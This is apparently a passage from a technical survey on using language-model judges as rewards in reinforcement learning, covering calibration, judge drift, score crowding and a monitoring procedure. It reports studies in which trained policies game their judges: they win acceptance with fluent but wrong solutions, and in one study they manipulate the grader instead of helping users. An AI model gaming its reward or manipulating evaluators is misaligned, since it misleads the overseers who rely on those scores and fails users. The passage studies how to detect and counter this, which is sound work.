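If 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, this loss is lowest when the judge rates A higher 60% of the time and never ties the two. For example, the judge could always give B a 5, and give A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. The expected scores would be 5.8 for A and 5.0 for B. A developer can't recover the 60% share from the difference between these averages, and should compute it from both rating distributions instead. However, most pairs have only one label, which pushes the judge towards ratings of 9 and 1 even where people would disagree.

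To give the ratings a fixed meaning, Chen and colleagues labeled answers as bad, normal or good and trained the judge to put its probability on ratings of 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9, respectively. On RewardBench, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for the untrained 32-billion-parameter model, 10.6% for OPRM and 5.2% for OPRM with the quality labels. They merged the ratings into the same three tiers before computing the ECE, so the result shows that ratings in different tiers, such as 9 and 2, differ in meaning, but it doesn't show that ratings within a tier, such as 8.35 and 8.00, do.

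The quality labels made the scores more comparable across prompts, with good answers mostly above 7 and bad ones below 3. But the 32-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on four ranking benchmarks fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.9%. A developer could use such scores to drop prompts on which every answer is bad. The labels would help little in GRPO training, because GRPO subtracts the mean score of each prompt's answers and so discards most of the information the labels added.

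## Checking the scores while the policy trains

A developer fits a calibration curve to a fixed set of answers, but the reward then trains the policy to produce different answers for the judge to grade. *PromptOps* (2026), a paper on maintaining judges after deployment, calls a judge's loss of agreement with human graders "judge drift" and points out that it can happen even if the judge stays the same.

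### How training breaks calibration

Suppose a judge gives 100 of the policy's answers a score of 0.9, and 90 of them are correct, so the judge is calibrated at that score. Each training update changes the policy's parameters, which affects both how common each score is and the mix of correct and wrong answers at that score. If only the first changed, 90% of the answers with a 0.9 would still be correct. But perhaps the 10 wrong answers scored 0.9 because of their confident tone, which is easier to learn than the mathematics. If confident wrong answers become ten times as common and the number of correct ones stays the same, the judge gives 190 answers a 0.9, and only 47% of them are correct.

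The scores may also leave the range that the calibration data covered, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) lists among the ways a calibration can fail on a new policy. A curve fitted mostly to scores between 0.2 and 0.8 is based on little data near 0.97, where training pushes the scores.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed such a failure in small runs on grade-school mathematics. The judges read a problem and a solution without the reference answer and gave a "Yes" or "No" without a critique. The reward was the gap between the logits of the two words after Platt scaling. Wang fitted the scaling to answers that the policies wrote just before reinforcement learning and then froze it, so the calibration data matched the graded answers when training began.

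Wang tracked the judges' errors by setting a cutoff score for each judge and policy so that 80% of correct answers passed at the start. The table shows the share of wrong answers that passed the cutoff during training and the policy's accuracy on 200 test problems.

| Judge | Policy | AUROC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
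| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |

By step 150, the 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 91% of the smaller policy's test answers, although only 25% were correct. At least 66% of the answers were therefore wrong but passed the cutoff. Most of these were fluent solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic error.

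The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points with the answer key as the reward, so the training recipe could improve it. The smaller policy gained too little with the answer key to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them, though its collapse under the weaker judges is. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, a higher AUROC at the start was associated with fewer new errors later (rank correlation −0.69), so AUROC on the policy's own answers is worth measuring before a run. The result comes from one task, with judges of at most 8 billion parameters and no penalty for moving away from the starting model during training.

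### Scores that crowd towards the top

As a policy earns more reward, its scores approach the top of the scale and the gaps between them shrink. Two answers whose log-odds differ by 0.5 may score 0.50 and 0.62 in the middle of the scale but 0.980 and 0.988 near the top, where the gap is about a sixteenth as large. Dr. GRPO therefore takes smaller steps, while GRPO enlarges the gap again, along with any noise.

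A judge that looks better on fixed data may reach this region sooner. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with four probes, which read the probability that an answer meets a criterion from the judge's hidden state. GPT-4o supplied the labels for the probes and graded the trained policies.

| Size of the probe's model | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers (F1) | Score of the trained policy |
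|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |

Training with each of the four probes raised the policy's score above the untrained 0.232, but the most accurate probe produced the lowest-scoring trained policy. The paper suggests that the larger probes gave more rollouts scores near the limit, so scores varied less within groups. Each probe was used in only one run, so part of the pattern may be chance.

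Crowding can also appear late in training. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that alternated between learning to answer prompts and learning to write the rubrics for grading the answers. All the scores were tied in 27% to 32% of groups at the checkpoints up to step 800, and in 44% at step 1,000. With the paper's own training method, which reacts to such ties, the overall rate was 24.5%, and most of the tied groups had high scores.

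*What Broke & Why* distinguishes two patterns in training logs. If the scores within each group become identical early in training, the policy no longer has a signal to learn from. If scores within groups still vary but the average has levelled off near a maximum, the policy has probably learned what it can from the task, and changing the settings will mostly add noise. This interpretation works when rewards come from an answer key. With a judge, the average may instead have levelled off because the scale can't register further improvement, and the logs alone aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

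### Calibration measured on the policy's own answers

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured calibration throughout training for their method, Reinforcement Learning from Calibrated Decision Rewards (RLCDR). Their 26.1-billion-parameter judge, FxAI-DM, comes from their company, FuturixAI. It is based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B and has a trained head that returns a probability for each option it is given, without writing any text. For the reward, the judge estimated the probability that the final answer was correct. The program averaged this estimate over both orders of the options, then applied Platt scaling.

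They fitted the scaling to 1,024 labelled answers to mathematics problems, 36% of them correct, and froze it for the whole run. The answers came from four other language models, not from the policy. The figure of about a hundred labels in the paper's abstract applies to some of the tests on fixed data, not to the training runs.

The policy was the Qwen3-1.7B model from the small training run at the beginning. They compared five conditions:

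- the calibrated probability from FxAI-DM
- a softmax judge, which used the original Qwen3.8-27B with the same prompt, option orders and calibration labels, but read the probabilities of the option letters
- the answer key, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one
- a random reward of 0 or 1
- no reinforcement learning

In every training run, the program checked the rollouts against the answer key, which gave 25,600 labelled rollouts per run. Only the answer-key run used the results of these checks as a reward.

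| Measured on the run's own rollouts | FxAI-DM | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average reward minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranks the correct answer first when seven of eight are wrong | 59.3% | 52.3% |

Both judges' average scores were below the policy's accuracy, and neither gap widened over the 100 steps, so there was no sign of reward hacking. FxAI-DM's calibration error (ECE) was about half the softmax judge's, but this overstates the difference for training. ECE can't be smaller than the average gap between reward and accuracy, so most of each judge's error came from scores that were too low. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on reward models for programming agents, describes calibration error as a bias that multiplies each answer's gradient. Dr. GRPO cancels the part of this bias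 that a whole group shares. The rest is the extra underscoring of correct answers, which brings their scores closer to those of wrong answers and makes the training steps smaller.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, with four attempts per problem.

| Reward | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Random | 71.2 | 72.8 |
| Softmax judge | 74.8 | 75.5 |
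| FxAI-DM | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 74.4 | 76.9 |

After 100 steps, the FxAI-DM policy scored 4.65 points above the untrained model (95% interval 3.0 to 6.55) and 4.0 points above the policy trained with random rewards, so the reward itself caused most of the gain. It matched the policy trained on the answer key to within two points either way. Both policies wrote longer solutions, about 1,050 tokens instead of 837, which suggests that the extra length came from learning the task rather than from a weakness in the judge.

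The lead of 1.30 points over the softmax judge may be due to chance. Its interval runs from −0.50 to +3.10 ($p = 0.16$), and the softmax policy was ahead at step 50. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy. They point out that in 57% of groups all eight answers were right or all eight were wrong, so ranking right answers above wrong ones more accurately could help in only the other 43%.

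The experiment also doesn't show that calibration improves training, because both judges went through Platt scaling with the same labels. Testing that would require training another policy on FxAI-DM's raw scores. The experiment compares two ways of reading a probability, but the judges also differ internally. A new head on the original Qwen model reduced its Brier score on fixed answers from 0.217 to 0.198, while a new head on FxAI-DM reached 0.177, so about half of the advantage came from changes inside the model. Each condition had only one run, all runs were on mathematics, and a judge about 15 times the size of the policy supplied the reward.

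### Hard problems and other subjects

Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained the policy on only the 1,758 problems that it solved at most three times in eight attempts. For these runs, they added partial credit. FxAI-DM estimated where the first error occurred, and the reward was

$$r = p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)\,h$$

where $p$ is the calibrated probability of a correct answer and $h$ is the expected share of steps before the first error. A failed attempt that goes wrong late thus earns more than one that goes wrong at once.

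On these problems the judge was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were, and the ECE rose to 0.11. It still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89. After 50 steps, the policy trained with the judge reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% using the answer key alone and 75.7% using the answer key plus partial credit. Neither the judge result nor the partial credit result differed significantly from that of the answer key alone.

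The paper attributes the overconfidence to calibration data of mixed difficulty, and simple arithmetic shows that this could be enough. Suppose that in the calibration data correct answers scored 0.60 on average and wrong ones 0.225. With 36% of answers correct, the average score is 0.36, as it should be. If correct and wrong answers keep these averages but only 17% are correct, the average score is 0.29. By Bayes' theorem, the correction is to lower every score's log-odds by the change in the log-odds of success:

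$$\log\frac{0.36}{0.64} - \log\frac{0.17}{0.83} = 1.01$$

A score of 0.50 then becomes 0.27. The same reasoning may explain why the scores were too low on the full training set, where the policy probably solved more than 36% of the problems.

Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller gap than under the answer key, which gives 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor blame the judge's poor calibration, but partial credit must explain much of the difference. If wrong answers had averaged 0.41 without partial credit, the overall average could not have been 0.28. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating the judge with about a hundred labelled hard answers but have not tested this in training.

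The curve fitted to mathematics was applied to fixed answers from other subjects without new labels. The last column shows how often answers were correct when FxAI-DM's raw score was above 0.9.

| Test set | FxAI-DM, ECE before → after | Softmax judge, ECE before → after | Correct above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (used for the fit) | 0.084 → 0.048 | 0.133 → 0.062 | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.096 → 0.074 | 0.094 → 0.115 | 94% |
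| IFEval (instructions) | 0.086 → 0.075 | 0.199 → 0.300 | 91% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.118 → 0.088 | 0.100 → 0.110 | 76% |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.162 → 0.142 | 0.211 → 0.233 | 74% |

The curve helped FxAI-DM everywhere but hurt the softmax judge in every new subject, so developers can't assume that a calibration that worked on the original subject will transfer to others. FxAI-DM remained overconfident about code, probably because a model that reads a program without running it can miss failures that occur only in rare cases. Using a hundred labelled programs reduced the error from 0.142 to 0.090.

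Agnihotri and Kapoor compared FxAI-DM with a scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, only on fixed data. With 100 calibration labels for each model, FxAI-DM had the lower (better) Brier score on PPE (0.184 versus 0.217) and JudgeBench (0.297 versus 0.352). The scalar model scored lower on RM-Bench (0.079 versus 0.160) and RewardBench 2 (0.153 versus 0.214), whose preference pairs resemble its training data. They did not train any policy with rewards from a scalar model or from a judge that writes critiques.

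### Reasoning judges and a stronger reference judge

A run of 100 steps may be too short for a policy to find a judge's weaknesses. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 steps on general requests. These requests have no answer key, so the researchers used a stronger language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used its scores both to train smaller Qwen3 judges and to evaluate the final policies.

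The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate scores. In policy training, Liu and colleagues used the expected score over the ten digits as the reward from both kinds of judge, to get finer differences between answers. The reasoning judges wrote their reasoning before the program read the digit probabilities.

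Non-reasoning and reasoning judges agreed with the reference judge about equally well on fixed answers. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9. But the two kinds of judge gave very different results in training. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the reference judge first rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either, nor did a set of rubrics from the reference judge.

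Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned almost the highest possible scores from their own judge, but their scores from the reference judge rose as well, slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from the Llama-3.1-8B policy and found that in all of them it manipulated the grader instead of trying to help the user, even though the training had succeeded by the reference judge's scores. Warnings in the reference judge's instructions did not stop this. The policy also won 89.6% of comparisons against a baseline model on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 was the grader.

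Policies seem to have scored well with the reference judge because the judges used to train them had learned to imitate its reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge without that stage, and its agreement with the reference judge was 86.0, almost the same as the 4-billion-parameter judge's. Policies trained with it still scored badly with the reference judge. The judges that learned by imitation may have picked up the reference judge's weaknesses along with its standards, in which case a policy that exploited them would also exploit the reference judge. Longer reasoning also improved policies' scores with the reference judge. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens led to worse policies than those that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 led to the best.

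When the reward was an answer's win rate against the other seven in its group, the policy trained with a reasoning judge again learned to manipulate graders, and training took about six times as long. Neither expected scores nor win rates protect against a judge that gives high marks to worthless answers.

### A monitoring procedure

At every step, the program can compute four figures from scores it already has: the average reward, the tie rate, the spread within groups and the share of groups at the top of the scale. For the tie rate, Chen and colleagues count the pairs in a group whose rewards differ by less than a small tolerance $\epsilon$:

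$$\tau = \frac{\#\{i<j : |r_i - r_j| < \epsilon\}}{G(G-1)/2}$$

The standard deviation of each group's rewards, averaged over the batch, shows partial ties, which the share of completely tied groups doesn't capture. A group counts as saturated if its standard deviation is below one threshold and its mean reward is above another. Because the share of saturated groups fluctuates from batch to batch, Chen and colleagues smooth it over time. They set most of the initial thresholds from the first 50 steps of training, which suits judges with different scales.

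These figures can't show whether the scores are right, so the developer also needs labels for fresh rollouts. With $y_i$ as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the gap between reward and truth and its standard error are

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i - y_i), \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r-y)}{n}}$$

If the variance is 0.1, the standard error is 0.045 with 50 labels and 0.022 with 200, so about 160 labels are enough to detect a gap of 0.05. These figures assume one rollout per prompt, because answers to the same problem tend to share errors. Labeling another 10 or 20 complete groups shows whether correct answers still score higher than wrong ones on the same prompt.

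The average gap can hide a failure, because low scores for correct answers offset high scores for wrong ones. The developer should also compute the average reward separately for correct and wrong answers, and label some extra rollouts that received top scores, since exploitation appears there first. These extra rollouts must have less weight in $g$, because counting them fully would overstate the problem.

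| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More ties, but the labelled answers differ in quality | The scale or criteria are too coarse for the current policy | Change the readout to expected scores, repeated judgements or comparisons, or write harder criteria |
| More ties, and the labelled answers are equally good | The policy has mastered these prompts | Replace the prompts |
| Few exact ties, but a shrinking spread near the top | Scores are crowding at the end of the scale | Write harder criteria, and leave out the division by the standard deviation |
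| A wide spread among equally good answers | Noise or oversensitivity | Average more judgements or merge close scores |
| A growing gap between reward and truth, with correct answers still ahead within groups | The calibration no longer fits | Refit the curve on fresh labels |
| Rising reward, flat or falling accuracy, and wrong answers scoring as high as correct ones | The policy is exploiting the judge | Stop, return to an earlier checkpoint and change the judge |

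To separate the first two rows without labels, Chen and colleagues check how much the answers in a tied group differ in wording and meaning. Their method ignores the group if the answers are nearly identical. If the answers vary, it treats the rubric as the problem and uses the group to train a better one. The policy trained this way averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for a policy trained with rubric updates on a fixed schedule. The check can be wrong because answers can differ a lot and still be equally good. If the ties come from a correctness check that every rollout passes, one option is to add a judge's score for the reasoning to the reward, which *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) investigates.

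Refitting the Platt curve works only while the judge still ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In Wang's runs with the weakest judges, nearly all wrong answers came to pass the cutoff that most correct ones had passed at the start. A new curve would lower all these scores without separating right from wrong. The policy update also doesn't need a refit when the error is the same for every answer in a group. With Dr. GRPO, a new curve can make the step size jump.

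Refitting is reasonable when the gap has moved by at least 0.05 and by more than two standard errors. How often to check depends on how fast the policy changes. *C-GRPO* (2026) recalibrates at fixed intervals and derives a bound on the error that builds up in between. The bound grows with the square root of the number of steps, so checking a quarter as often would at most double the error. This assumes gradual change, but policies can change suddenly, as in Liu and colleagues' runs after step 700. After 13 to 49 steps in Wang's runs, the judges were accepting 30% of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. Checking every 10 steps is sensible at first, with longer intervals once several checks in a row show no change.

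Rising accuracy on training rollouts doesn't by itself show that the policy is improving. In one of Wang's runs, accuracy rose by 23 points at the training temperature, but by only 3.5 points when the policy always chose the most likely token, and that smaller rise could be chance. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured. The developer should therefore also test the policy on held-out problems with the settings that users will get.

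If a judge runs on a commercial service, its scores can also shift when the provider updates the model. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labeled answers at every check. Because the answers stay the same, a shift in their scores means the judge has changed.

For essays and other tasks without an answer key, people have to supply the labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which human raters label about 300 texts a week, including both texts the judge passed and texts it rejected. The judge counts as reliable as long as its agreement with the raters stays within the range of the raters' agreement with one another. The raters also noticed recurring faults that didn't show up in the agreement figures. A second language model is cheaper than human raters but can't replace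 them, since gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both gave high marks to answers that a person could see were useless after reading a few.
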